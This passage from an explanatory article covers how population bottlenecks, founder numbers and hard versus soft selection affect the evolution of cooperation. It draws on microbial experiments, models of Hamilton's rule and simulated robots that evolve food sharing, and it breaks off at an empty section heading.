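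In *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities*, van Tatenhove-Pel, de Groot and colleagues (2021) repeatedly grew nutrient-exchanging bacteria in water droplets suspended in oil, varying the number of founders. They emphasise that, in many natural systems, cells can grow to low concentrations without help from cooperators. The simulation includes such growth, since groups of only free-riders still reach about 100 individuals. If those groups grew less, all-cooperator groups would have a larger relative advantage, and the boundaries on the map would move.

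The boundaries would also depend on how the shared benefit increases with cooperation. In the simulation, each additional cooperator increases the growth rate by the same amount, whereas the benefit of pyoverdine levelled off. In their 2019 review, Cremer and colleagues accept that such details can change which values of n0 and T favour cooperators. The two mechanisms probably apply more widely than the exact numbers.

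### Starting from a single cooperator

The map shows what happens on average once cooperators are present. But a new trait usually starts with one mutant, which has no other cooperators to benefit from and can easily disappear by chance. Melbinger and colleagues simulated this by placing a single cooperator in one of 200 groups, which made it one of about 1,000 founders when n0 = 5.

Two of the runs used n0 = 5 and T = 4, a combination that lies in the map's coexistence region. In one, the cooperators became established, and in every cycle their share then rose while groups grew and fell after the groups filled up. In the other, the cooperators died out at the fifth regrouping. A mutant's descendants can lose to free-riders inside their group, and even if some survive, the program may not pick any of them as founders. Most extinctions happened in the first few cycles, when there were few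 cooperators to pick.

For long T, the researchers estimated the chance of survival by assuming that free-riders take over every mixed group. The mutant must then found its group alone, which has a probability of e^(−n0):

| Average founders, n0 | Chance that the mutant is alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

Even the last of these is high for a trait that loses in every mixed group. A trait with no effect that started in one of 1,000 founders would have only a 0.1% chance of eventually spreading to the whole population.

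The estimate matched the simulations with long cycles, but it covers only the first cycle. With n0 = 5, a mutant that founds a group alone produces about 990 descendants. These make up nearly 5% of the population and supply almost 50 of the next 1,000 founders, so they are very unlikely to disappear when those founders are drawn. But the average number of all-cooperator groups they would then form is only about one third. If T were long enough for free-riders to take over every mixed group, the cooperators would usually die out soon afterwards. The longest cycles for which the paper shows survival odds had T = 10, which may have been short enough for some cooperators to survive in mixed groups.

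Short cycles improve a cooperative mutant's odds because its descendants can survive alongside free-riders until the next regrouping. With T = 2, the chance of survival fell only slowly as n0 increased. With n0 = 5, cooperators could still establish themselves when cooperating slowed their reproduction by up to 20%, when they increased group growth by much less than the standard amount, and when the time between regroupings varied at random.

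Cooperators are less likely to take over the whole population than to survive, except when n0 is very small. The two chances are then the same, because cooperators that survive the first cycles go on to replace all the free-riders. If T is short, the chance of a takeover drops sharply as n0 increases and the population enters the coexistence region, while the chance of survival keeps falling slowly. If T is long, both chances fall quickly as n0 increases, because a single mutant's descendants rarely become a large enough share of the population to pass the threshold.

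## Why a group's output must count in the next round

In the *E. coli* experiment and the simulations based on it, groups that grew larger supplied more of the next round's founders, which is called hard selection. Under soft selection, every group supplies the same number of founders whatever its output. A training program that copied equal numbers of agents from every team would be using soft selection.

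Under hard selection, the next founders come from a pool of the two groups from the first section, and 64% of that pool are cooperators. Under soft selection, each group supplies half of the founders, so only about 47% are cooperators. Cooperators started at 50%, so their share rises under hard selection and falls under soft selection, even though the groups' growth was the same in both cases.

### No advantage under soft selection

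Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, studied soft selection in groups connected by migration. Everyone interacts with everyone else in the same group, and a cooperator gives each partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. In a group of N individuals with k cooperators, the average payoffs are

cooperator: b(k − 1)/(N − 1) − c

free-rider: bk/(N − 1)

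An individual's growth rate is 1 − ε + ε × payoff, where ε (w in the paper) is a small number that sets the strength of selection. In a group of N, a free-rider's payoff is higher than a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1). The first term is what a cooperator gives up to help, and the second arises because a cooperator cannot help itself. If b = 10 and c = 1, each cooperator in a group of five with two cooperators gets 1.5 and each free-rider gets 5, a difference of 3.5. In a group of 500 with 200 cooperators, the payoffs are 2.99 and 4.01, and c accounts for almost all of the difference of 1.02.

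The researchers placed a single cooperator among D groups of N individuals and calculated the chance that its descendants would take over the whole population. With migration between all groups, or around a ring or across a grid, the chance is

1/(ND) − (ε/2N)[b + c(N − 1)]

A mutation with no effect takes over with probability 1/(ND), and cooperators always do worse. A larger benefit b lowers their chances further. With five groups of 18, c = 1 and ε = 0.001, a neutral mutant takes over 1.11% of the time, a cooperator with b = 2 about 1.06%, and one with b = 10 about 1.04%. The benefit goes to the cooperator's competitors inside its group, and the group gains nothing in return because its output does not affect how many migrants it sends out.

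A star-shaped arrangement, in which a central group exchanges migrants with all the others, can improve a cooperator's chances if most migration runs outwards from the centre. But it also improves the chances of any harmful mutation, because it weakens selection in general.

Earlier models placed one individual, instead of a group, at each point of a network. Under some rules for replacing individuals that die, cooperators could spread if b/c was larger than the average number of neighbours. In those models, an individual's payoff directly affected whether its offspring spread across the network. Moawad and colleagues kept migration independent of payoffs, and the advantage for cooperators disappeared.

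### The condition under hard selection

*Promotion of cooperation in deme-structured populations with growth-merging dynamics* (Ribière, Abbara and Bitbol, 2026) uses the same game but merges all the groups after they have grown. Each new group then starts with exactly n0 individuals picked at random from the merged population. Every group has the same capacity, K, so the model leaves out the further advantage that all-cooperator groups would gain by ending up larger than the rest.

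If x is the overall share of cooperators, its average change over a full cycle is

ε × s_eff × x(1 − x)

The effective fitness, s_eff, is positive when cooperators gain on average and negative when they lose. It is different from the s in the pyoverdine equations, which measured how much producing the shared good slowed growth. If N_T is the size of a group after growing for a time T, the formula is

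s_eff = gain − loss

gain = (b − c) × T × (1 − N_T/K) × (D − 1)/(D n0)

loss = [c ln(N_T/n0) + b ln(n0(N_T − 1)/(N_T(n0 − 1)))] × (n0 − 1)/n0

The gain comes from differences between groups. More cooperative groups grow faster, in proportion to b − c, and this advantage builds up over the time T. The factor 1 − N_T/K is the fraction of the capacity that a group has not used by then. A faster-growing group is in effect slightly ahead in time, which makes it larger only while groups are still growing.

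The last factor, (D − 1)/(D n0), measures how much the groups differ at the start. Like the variance from random founding, it is proportional to 1/n0, so doubling the number of founders halves it. The gain is slightly smaller when there are few groups, because some of the chance variation then shifts the whole population instead of making the groups differ.

The loss comes from free-riders gaining inside groups. The cost c matters more the longer a group grows, and the term with b is there because cooperators get no benefit from their own help. As n0 increases, the loss falls much less than the gain, and it can rise if b is small. The term with b shrinks because missing out on one's own help matters less in a larger group, but most of the cost remains. The last factor, (n0 − 1)/n0, rises from 0.5 with two founders to 0.95 with twenty, because larger founding groups are more likely to be mixed.

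Suppose five groups each have ten founders, a capacity of 1,000 and a growth time of 3, which is long enough for a small group to grow about twentyfold. Each group reaches about 169 individuals. With c = 1 and b = 30, the gain is 5.79 and the loss is 5.23, so cooperators increase. With b = 20, the gain is 3.79 and the loss is 4.33, so they decrease. If b stays at 30, raising the number of founders per group from two to twenty cuts the gain from 33.5 to 2.5, but the loss only from 11.5 to 3.9. The following table gives the ratio of b to c at which the gain equals the loss.

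| Founders, n0 | Required b/c, with K = 1,000 and T = 3 | Required b/c, with unlimited growth and very long T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 66.3 | 24.8 |

When capacity is limited, going from two founders to twenty makes the requirement about 20 times as strict, partly because groups with more founders fill up sooner. At T = 3, groups with two founders have reached 4% of capacity, compared with 29% for groups with twenty.

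If groups never fill up and T is very long, the required ratio is (D n0 − 1)/(D − 1), which is close to n0 when there are many groups.

The overall share of cooperators, x, does not appear in s_eff, so if cooperators gain on average when they are rare, they also gain when they are common. The free-riders' lead here depends only on group size. In the previous section's simulations, their lead was larger in more cooperative groups, and the two types could coexist. The formula also assumes that selection is too weak to make groups very different in size. It therefore cannot replace the earlier map of outcomes, but it shows how each part of the life cycle affects cooperation when selection is weak.

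Ribière and colleagues also calculated that a single cooperative mutant needs the same ratio of b to c to be more likely to take over than a neutral one. They checked this with 100 million simulated runs for each setting, using five groups with ten founders each. A neutral mutant has a 2% chance of taking over such a population. The cooperator's chance rose above 2% at a ratio of about 25, as the formula predicts. Selection was very weak, so the improvement was small. Even at a ratio of 50, the formula gives a chance of only about 2.1%. In a single mixed population of the same total size, cooperators never did better than neutral mutants.

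### Mixing before groups reach capacity

A longer growth time first helps cooperators and then hurts them. This table uses the same formula for five groups with ten founders and a capacity of 1,000.

| Growth time, T | Group size when mixed | Required b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 400 |
| 1 | 27 | 55 |
| 2 | 69 | 28 |
| 3 | 169 | 25 |
| 4 | 355 | 30 |
| 5 | 600 | 58 |
| 6 | 803 | 4,600 |

T = 3 is the most favourable of these times, and groups are then only about one sixth full. By T = 6 they are 80% full, and cooperators gain only if the benefit is enormous. Soon after that, no benefit is large enough. The groups are by then the same size and supply the same number of founders, so hard selection has the same effect as soft selection.

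Ribière and colleagues illustrate the rise and fall with five groups of 20 founders, made up of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% cooperators. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, the overall share of cooperators stays above its starting level until a time of about 5.5, then drops below it. The researchers chose the starting shares by hand, and these vary about nine times as much as random founding with 20 individuals would produce on average. With random founding, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10 would be far too low. A single round of growth can therefore make cooperation look easier to sustain than it is over repeated rounds.

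The rise and fall resembles the temporary gain in the pyoverdine experiment, where the less cooperative wells caught up partly because they eventually had enough of the shared molecule. In this model, however, cooperation never stops being useful, and the groups become equal only because they reach the same capacity.

### Hamilton's one-generation groups

At very short growth times, cooperators cannot gain even under hard selection. W. D. Hamilton studied the extreme case in 1975, in which groups form at random, last one generation and then break up. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, restate his model as a public goods game. A cooperator gives up an amount c, which is multiplied by m and divided among the other members of its group. Groups with more cooperators produce more offspring, and the next groups form at random from all the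 offspring.

If everyone has one parent and inherits its behaviour, the share of cooperators, x, changes in one generation by

−c x(1 − x) / [1 + c(m − 1)x]

This is negative for any mixture, whatever the value of m or the size of the groups. A larger benefit only slows the decline in the cooperators' share. With c = 0.1 and half of the population cooperating, the share falls by 2.1 percentage points if m = 5 and by 0.7 if m = 50.

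A cooperator does not benefit from its own contribution, and its partners are a random sample of the population, so it is no more likely than a free-rider to receive help from others. Groups with many cooperators produce more offspring, but free-riders in those groups get enough of the extra output to cancel the cooperators' advantage.

Growth inside groups changes this, because cooperators can then help others that descend from the same founder. In Ribière's model, s_eff falls at a rate of at least c just after groups form, whatever the benefit, as in Hamilton's model. It can become positive only after the founders have had time to produce relatives. A bottleneck therefore does not help this kind of cooperation if there is no growth between regroupings, even if each group has only two founders.

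Hamilton's result has two exceptions. In the first, a cooperator also receives an equal share of its own contribution. Cooperation then spreads when m is larger than the number of group members, because each cooperator gets back more than it contributed, although free-riders in the same group still do better.

Fontanari and Santos found the other exception in sexual reproduction. If every offspring needs two different parents from the same group and is equally likely to inherit either parent's behaviour, cooperation can spread even when cooperators get nothing back from their own contributions. The effect is clearest in groups of two. A cooperator and a free-rider must mate with each other, so on average half of their offspring cooperate, and the free-rider gains nothing from its higher payoff. Pairs of cooperators have more offspring than other pairs. This exception does not apply to organisms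 with only one parent, such as dividing bacteria.

### How chance during growth can help

The formula for s_eff includes chance only when new groups form, and each group then grows at a fixed rate. Ribière and colleagues also ran simulations in which each individual divided at random times, and cooperators were more likely to take over. If a cooperator happens to divide early, the extra cooperator makes the group grow faster from then on, which multiplies the effect of the early division, whereas an early division by a free-rider slows the group's growth. Chance gains by cooperators therefore add more to the whole population than equally likely gains by free-riders.

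Random divisions also make groups more different from one another. Cremer and colleagues compare the process to repeatedly drawing a marble from an urn and returning it with a second marble of the same colour, so that a few early draws can have a lasting effect on the mixture. If growth is random in this way and neither type has an advantage, the variance between large groups is 2/(n0 + 1) times x(1 − x), compared with 1/n0 times x(1 − x) without random divisions. With ten founders, this raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.18 times x(1 − x). So if the formula predicts that cooperators will gain, random growth probably won't prevent it.

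Chance can even favour cooperators in a population that never divides into groups. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, modelled cooperators and free-riders whose total number rises and falls with the supply of a shared good. A population of only cooperators is larger than one of only free-riders. If cooperating puts an individual at no disadvantage, a single mutant's chance of taking over is 1 divided by the number of individuals it has to replace. So a cooperator entering a population of 50 free-riders has a 2% chance, while a free-rider entering one of 100 cooperators has a 1% chance.

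Cooperators can keep this advantage if cooperation is cheap enough. With N_c for the average size of an all-cooperator population and N_f for the average size of an all-free-rider population, both measured without the cost, the condition is approximately

cost < ln(N_c/N_f)/N_f

where the cost is the fraction by which cooperation lowers the basic birth rate. For populations of 100 and 50, the limit is 1.4%. For populations of 10,000 and 5,000, it is only 0.014%. Without the random element, free-riders would win at any cost above zero.

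Dividing a large population into many small patches makes the effect more plausible, because chance stays strong within each patch. It also doubles the highest cost that cooperators can bear, to 2.8% in the smaller example, because cooperative patches hold more individuals and so send out more migrants, which is again a form of hard selection. The calculation assumes that individuals rarely move between patches and that the shared good stays in place. The effect weakens if either moves quickly.

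Constable and colleagues point to a yeast experiment on agar plates, in which free-riders that started at 1% became undetectable after about 800 generations. The result fits their model, but it does not rule out the simpler explanation that cooperators benefited from growing next to their relatives.

This effect probably contributes little to the success of frequent bottlenecks. It favours a mutant entering a population that has already settled at its normal size. If a population starts with equal numbers of both types, and cooperating reduces an individual's reproduction at all, free-riders are more likely to take over. Frequent regrouping keeps populations well below their normal size, where reproducing quickly matters more than belonging to a population that could eventually grow large.

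### A separate mechanism or kin selection

Some biologists would object that none of these models contains a new explanation for cooperation. Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2020), in *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery*, examined 195 prominent papers on the evolution of cooperation and altruism. Altruism evolved in the models of 89 papers, 46 of which attributed it to relatedness. The other 43 attributed it to something else, such as network structure, or denied that relatedness played a role. In all 43, individuals reproduced and interacted locally, so those that helped one another tended to be related. Kay and colleagues conclude that space is "merely a proxy for relatedness patterns". They apply the same reasoning to behaviour that spreads by imitation, since individuals can share a behaviour through copying as well as descent.

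Their argument explains many of the results of the models above. With unlimited growth, long cycles and many groups, Ribière's condition becomes b/c > n0. This is Hamilton's rule, bR > c, with relatedness R = 1/n0. In Hamilton's one-generation groups, members are no more closely related than random members of the population, so R is zero and cooperation fails.

Kin selection can also explain why soft selection removes the advantage. Kay and colleagues note that relatives who live together also compete with one another, which can cancel the benefit of helping. Under soft selection, each group supplies a fixed number of founders, so helping one relative reproduce takes a place from another member of the group, who is often a relative too. Hard selection lets a more productive group supply more founders, so its extra offspring can displace members of other groups instead.

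Like Gardner, Cremer and colleagues regard kin selection and group selection as mathematically equivalent, but they object that neither explains what keeps relatedness high. The point goes back to 1955, when the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a gene that made people jump into a river to save drowning children. He noted that it could spread only in rather small populations where most of the children were close relatives of the rescuer, which means that something about how the population lives has to keep relatives together.

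The disagreement is partly about what b and c mean. With ten founders, limited capacity and a growth time of 3, cooperation needs a benefit 25 times the cost, whereas putting the game's payoffs straight into Hamilton's rule with R = 1/10 gives a threshold of about 10. Kay and colleagues would say that using the payoffs this way misuses the rule, because b and c should measure effects on lifetime reproduction, including the effects of competition between relatives. But those effects depend on growth, capacity and regrouping, and finding them takes the same kind of calculation that Ribière and colleagues made.

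The 43 models also provide weaker evidence for predicting outcomes than for identifying a common cause. The reviewers judged from each model's assumptions whether relatedness would be positive, but did not calculate whether it was high enough for selection to favor cooperation. Their review makes a strong case that none of these models provides an alternative to relatedness, but experimenters cannot work out from it how many founders to use or when to mix the groups.

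For populations that go through bottlenecks, the relatedness and life-cycle accounts are fairly easy to combine. Relatedness explains why cooperators receive more help than free-riders, and the life cycle explains how that relatedness arises and whether it leads to more offspring.

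## Bacteria that evolve their own cheats

In the *E. coli* experiment and most of the models above, free-riders were present from the start. Two other experiments began with only cooperators, so cheats (many biologists' term for free-riding microbes) could arise only by mutation. Both experiments used at least about 1,000 cells per bottleneck, but in both, populations with tighter bottlenecks evolved differently from those with wider ones.

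### Biofilms with six bottleneck sizes

Brockhurst (2007) studied *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*. When this bacterium grows in a still tube of broth, mutants called wrinkly spreaders overproduce a cellulose-based polymer. The polymer holds them together in a biofilm, a mat of cells at the surface, where oxygen is easier to get. Producing the polymer slows a cell's growth. Further mutations create cheats, which are smooth cells that stop overproducing the polymer but still live in the mat and weaken it.

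Brockhurst isolated four wrinkly spreaders and started six populations from each, 24 in total. Every four days, he mixed each population thoroughly and moved a sample into fresh broth. The sample size, n0, ranged from about 1,000 to 100 million cells. After 16 days, cheats were more common in populations with wider bottlenecks. If bottleneck size had no effect, a trend this strong would arise about 3% of the time.

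Bottleneck size had a moderate effect. In Brockhurst's statistical model, it accounts for about 15% of the variation in the share of cooperators, the founding strain accounts for about 34%, and about half is unexplained. The strain mattered because cheats invaded some strains' biofilms more easily than others. The experiment had only one population for each combination of strain and bottleneck size, so it cannot show whether tight bottlenecks protect some strains better than others. It also ended after only a few bottlenecks, so cheats might have taken over later.

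Differences in density probably do not explain the result, since the total number of cells did not differ significantly between treatments. The group-growth and group-fixation mechanisms do not explain it either, because Brockhurst never mixed the populations, so a tube with a thriving biofilm could not supply founders to any other tube.

### How sampling removes rare cheats

If cheats make up a share f of a population, the chance that a random sample of n0 cells contains none is

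(1 − f)^n0 ≈ e^(−n0·f)

A cheat at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 is therefore absent from a sample of 1,000 cells about 90% of the time.

| Frequency of cheats | Absent from 10 cells | Absent from 1,000 cells | Absent from 100,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.004% | Almost never |
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | Almost never | Almost never |

The outcome depends on n0·f, the average number of cheats in a sample. The earlier models needed fewer than ten founders because free-riders were often common in them. If half the population free-rides, even a sample of two contains one free-rider on average. Brockhurst's populations started with cooperators only, so new cheats had to get through the bottleneck while still rare.

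Sampling leaves the average share of cheats unchanged at first. Nine in ten samples of 1,000 contain no cheats, but in the rest, cheats make up at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their previous frequency. The benefit comes later, because the cheats now occupy fewer populations.

Suppose cheats make up 1 in 10,000 cells in each of ten populations, and the ratio of cheats to cooperators then rises 10,000-fold. Without a bottleneck, cheats reach 50% in all ten. If a bottleneck of 1,000 cells first removes the cheats from nine populations and leaves one cheat in the tenth, cheats reach 91% there, but their average across all ten is only 9%. The average is lower because the cheats in the tenth population have few cooperators left to replace.

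### How fast new cheats appear

This protection lasts only until another cooperator mutates into a cheat. A population that regrows from 1,000 cells to a billion doubles about 20 times. If one cell in a million turns into a cheat at each doubling, new cheats make up about 20 cells in a million by the end, ignoring their growth advantage. The next sample of 1,000 cells then has about a 98% chance of containing no cheats. If one cell in 10,000 turns into a cheat at each doubling, the sample will contain two cheats on average and has only about a 14% chance of containing none. At that higher rate, the bottleneck would have to be about 50 cells for a 90% chance of containing no cheats.

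Harrison and Buckling (2011), in *Wider Access to Genotypic Space Facilitates Loss of Cooperation in a Bacterial Mutator*, examined how a higher mutation rate affects cooperation in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases pyoverdine and other iron-binding molecules. They had grown six ordinary populations and six with an unusually high mutation rate for 30 days, under conditions that favour cheats. Cheats appeared earlier and spread faster in the high-mutation populations, eventually dominating all six, while their numbers rose and fell in the ordinary populations.

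The cheats also differed in how well they competed once they were common. Harrison and Buckling mixed 32 of them with cooperators in roughly equal numbers. None of the 14 cheats from ordinary populations outcompeted the cooperators, but six of the 18 from high-mutation populations did. Besides producing cheats more often, a higher mutation rate may therefore produce cheats that can persist when few cooperators remain. However, the researchers tested few cheats and did not identify the mutations responsible.

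In the model in *Games of multicellularity* (2016), cheats destabilise cooperation inside a group once the mutation rate exceeds a critical value. Mutation also produces new cheats after each recovery in the model from *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*. How often free-riding reappears would matter in the same way for learning agents, which may discover it far more often than bacteria mutate into it.

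A tight bottleneck also gives any cheat that survives it more time to spread. A population that starts from 1,000 cells needs 20 doublings to reach a billion, while one that starts from 100 million needs only three or four. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution in microbial populations* (Izutsu, Lake and colleagues, 2024) studied this trade-off for mutations that help bacteria grow. In its simulations, populations adapted fastest with 8-fold dilutions when such mutations were rare, and with roughly 100-fold dilutions when they were common. Its experiment with 48 *E. coli* populations was consistent with the simulations in which these mutations were common, because populations adapted faster with 100-fold and 1,000-fold dilutions than with 8-fold ones.

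Cheating also helps a cell multiply, so if cheats arise often enough, tightening a wide bottleneck could speed their spread. Brockhurst's results suggest that the removal of rare cheats outweighed this effect in his biofilms.

### Four cooperative traits in one life cycle

In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits in an aggregative multicellular myxobacterium*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bottleneck favours every kind of cooperation in the same organism. They used *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that preys on other bacteria. When its cells starve, they gather into fruiting bodies, in which some become tough spores while most die.

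Each experimental cycle had four steps:

1. The bacteria grew in broth, where they shared the enzymes that digest protein.
2. They starved on agar for three days and formed fruiting bodies. The researchers then used heat to kill every cell that had not become a spore.
3. The spores germinated on a layer of *E. coli*, helped by molecules from neighbouring spores. For four days, the bacteria killed and digested this prey with shared antibiotics and enzymes.
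4. The researchers moved either 1% or 15% of the population into fresh broth.

They ran four lines with each bottleneck for ten cycles. Even the 1% bottleneck let through about 100,000 cells. In trials, tighter bottlenecks killed the populations. The table below compares the evolved bacteria with their ancestors.

| Trait | 1% bottleneck | 15% bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in broth | Better | About the same |
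| Spores produced in fruiting bodies | About the same | Far fewer |
| Predation | Worse | Better in two of three clones |
| Germination within four hours | Worse, with almost no spores germinating | Better, with almost all spores germinating |
| Competition over the whole cycle | About equal | Much better |

The tight bottleneck therefore favoured two cooperative traits and worked against the other two. It preserved spore production but did not improve it. Spore production differed greatly between the treatments, by more than a thousandfold in the first clones tested, because it collapsed under the loose bottleneck.

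For the last row, the researchers mixed evolved clones with the ancestor in equal numbers and took them through further cycles without bottlenecks. Clones from the 15% lines won easily, but part of their success over the whole cycle probably came from exploiting the ancestor. Most of them produced more spores alongside the ancestor than alone, and they reduced the ancestor's output. In one pair of clones from the same 15% population, the poor spore producer made about 25 times as many spores when mixed with the good one, whose own output fell about 40-fold. Clones that exploited the ancestor would lose that advantage in a population of their own kind, so their win does not mean that they were better cooperators.

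A single mutation can cause much of this behaviour. The researchers found the same altered gene in all three 15% clones that they sequenced. When they put it into the ancestor, spore production fell more than a millionfold. But this strain formed spores more efficiently than the unmodified ancestor when the two were mixed.

The removal of rare cheats explains these results less well than it explains Brockhurst's, because a sample of 100,000 cells will usually include any cheat more common than about 1 in 100,000. Kalathera and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to selection rather than chance. Both treatments grew to the same density in broth, so the 1% lines needed about four more doublings per cycle, or almost 40 over the experiment. These extra doublings would have favoured fast growth whatever happened to the cheats.

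The researchers also simulated a simplified cycle without predation. Bottleneck size did not affect the outcome, which depended on how much fitness cells lost by cooperating to form spores and how widely germinating cells shared their benefits. The researchers built a trade-off between sporulation and germination into the model, so it cannot explain where that trade-off comes from. They acknowledge that it also does not explain why each strategy evolved under its bottleneck.

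The evidence is limited because the detailed measurements came from only one of the four lines in each treatment, although fruiting bodies looked alike across the lines within each treatment. The researchers tested three clones from each measured line for most traits, 11 or 12 for spore production and only one for germination. All three sequenced clones from the 1% line shared one mutation, and all three from the 15% line shared another. The clones within each line therefore probably descend from a recent common mutant and are not independent tests. A chance mutation in one line could account for much of the measured difference. The experiment also used only two bottleneck sizes, so it cannot show whether an intermediate size would have preserved more of the traits.

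### Merging again after the bottleneck

A fungus experiment was better replicated and shows that the benefit of a bottleneck also depends on what happens after it. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, grew *Neurospora crassa* for 31 rounds, starting each round with single-celled spores. In eight lines, colonies from different spores could fuse and share their contents. In the other eight, a mutation prevented fusion, so each colony stayed separate.

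In both treatments, every spore was a one-cell bottleneck. But cheats arose by mutation in all eight lines with fusion, and spore yield in those lines fell to an average of a third of its original level. Yield did not change significantly in the lines without fusion. The cheats invested less in the growth that supports spore production and gained by fusing with colonies that invested more.

The treatments used different strains, which could have affected the result. To check this, the researchers paired three of the evolved strains with a nearly identical ancestor they could not fuse with, and the cheats' advantage disappeared. Some lines without fusion also contained low-yield strains, so cheats may still have gained something from neighbours without fusing. Single-cell founding protected cooperation only when the descendants of each founder stayed together long enough for their shared output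 to affect their success.

### The costs of tight bottlenecks

The *Myxococcus* results show how preserving one kind of cooperation can damage another. All three sequenced clones from the 1% line had a mutation in a gene that regulates compounds used in predation. Kalathera and colleagues suspect that producing less of these compounds left more resources for growth, but they could not confirm this by swapping the gene. Among the 13 wild strains they also measured, those producing more spores tended to germinate less well (correlation −0.60).

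The experimental cycle determined which side of this trade-off mattered more. Heat killed every cell that failed to become a spore, but slow germinators and poor predators had four days on the prey before the next step. A cycle that selected more strongly against slow germination might have preserved a different pair of traits.

Tight bottlenecks also discard useful variants. Vogwill, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution*, found that bottlenecks slowed adaptation to antibiotics in hundreds of *P. fluorescens* populations. Izutsu and colleagues instead saw faster adaptation at high dilutions, but even their tightest bottleneck let through more than 100,000 cells. In much smaller samples, a useful mutant is far more likely to disappear before it can spread.

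Chance can also fix harmful variants. Izutsu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers repeatedly restart populations from a single cell. Selection then has almost no effect unless a mutation is lethal, and because more mutations are harmful than helpful, the populations grow less well over time. A single-cell bottleneck gives the greatest protection against existing cheats, but whether a cooperator gets through it does not depend on the cooperator's health.

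In *Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic Persistence*, researchers exposed *E. coli* to an antibiotic every day and transferred as few as about 60 living cells in the first cycle. Most populations with the strongest dilution died out, probably because of the antibiotic combined with the small number of survivors.

Replacing failed populations with copies of successful ones can offset these losses. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, did this with wrinkly-spreader mats like Brockhurst's. They kept 15 sets of eight mats under each of two regimes. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, normally from the same set. In one regime, they excluded the cheats and restarted each mat from a wrinkly cell. In the other, they used the cheats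 to start the next generation, and a new wrinkly mutant had to arise from them to form the next mat.

After ten rounds, lines in both regimes produced more new mats than their ancestors had. In the regime without cheats, individual cells had also become better competitors, which was enough to explain this success. In the regime that used cheats, lines did better even though their mats contained fewer cells, so selection had begun to favour the reproduction of whole mats at the expense of their cells. One set of lines evolved a genetic switch that let its cells alternate quickly between the two forms. Excluding cheats prevented this kind of evolution, but depending on them was risky. In an earlier trial without replacement, all 120 lines that used cheats as seeds had died out by the sixth round.

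## Simulated robots evolved in related and unrelated teams

Bacteria in the experiments above differed mainly in simple inherited traits, such as whether a cell made a shared molecule. An artificial agent's behaviour usually depends on many numbers in a neural network, and changing one of them can alter several things the agent does. In two early studies, published in 2009 and 2011, researchers in Lausanne tested whether the same conditions favour cooperation in such agents. They evolved simulated robots whose networks had only 32 or 33 connections, very small by current standards.

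Each robot's genome was the list of its connection strengths, which stayed fixed throughout its life, so the robots did not learn. In every generation, a program scored the robots, copied the genomes of successful ones with random mutations, and formed new teams. T is therefore one lifetime. The bottleneck size, n0, is the number of different genomes used to fill a team, so a team of clones has one founder and a team of ten unrelated robots has ten.

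### Sharing food at a known cost

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, put eight robots and eight food items in an arena 50 centimetres square. The robots had to find the items and push them to a white wall. For each item a robot delivered, one output of its network determined whether it kept a reward c or gave it up so that the other seven robots split a reward b. The researchers chose the values of b and c.

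Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations. All 1,600 robots in a population competed to reproduce, each with a chance proportional to its own total reward, so more productive groups had more offspring, as under hard selection. The researchers combined five ratios of c to b with five levels of relatedness and ran 20 populations for each combination, or 500 in all.

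They set relatedness by cloning some robots more than others. The last column below follows from Hamilton's rule.

| Copies of each genome in a group | Founders, n0 | Relatedness | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 and 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 of each | 8 | 0 | No benefit is enough |

Two of these groups have three founders but very different relatedness. The earlier estimate of 1/n0 assumed that founders multiply equally in a large colony. If one founder supplies most of the group, relatedness is much higher. In the more even group, relatedness is lower than 1/n0 because a robot cannot share with itself, which has a noticeable effect in a group of only eight.

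The robots started with random networks and shared about half of the items they delivered. After 500 generations, they shared most items wherever relatedness was greater than c/b and few wherever it was smaller. When the two were equal, they still shared about half on average, but individual populations had drifted in different directions. The variation between populations was more than ten times as large as in the other treatments, as expected if neither sharing nor keeping had an advantage. The researchers tested relatedness in steps of about 0.25, so they could not locate the threshold precisely, but the drift is good evidence that it was at c/b.

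For example, if sharing costs a robot 1 and gives the others 4 in total, robots in the 6, 1 and 1 groups give an average of 2.1 to their own clones, and sharing spreads. In the 3, 3 and 2 groups, they give their clones an average of 1, just enough to balance the cost. Unrelated robots hardly shared even when the benefit was 100 times the cost. This matches Hamilton's one-generation groups, in which random grouping alone could not support costly help.

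The match is impressive because the networks did not meet several assumptions of the simple form of the rule. In two treatments the researchers examined closely, more than 40% of moderate mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot also carried another.

But the researchers kept the assumption that a shared item is worth b however many other robots are sharing, whereas the benefit of the shared molecule in the engineered *E. coli* levelled off. The robot experiment shows that the rule can hold when the link between genes and behaviour is complicated, but it did not test benefits that level off.

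### Choosing the team and choosing what to copy

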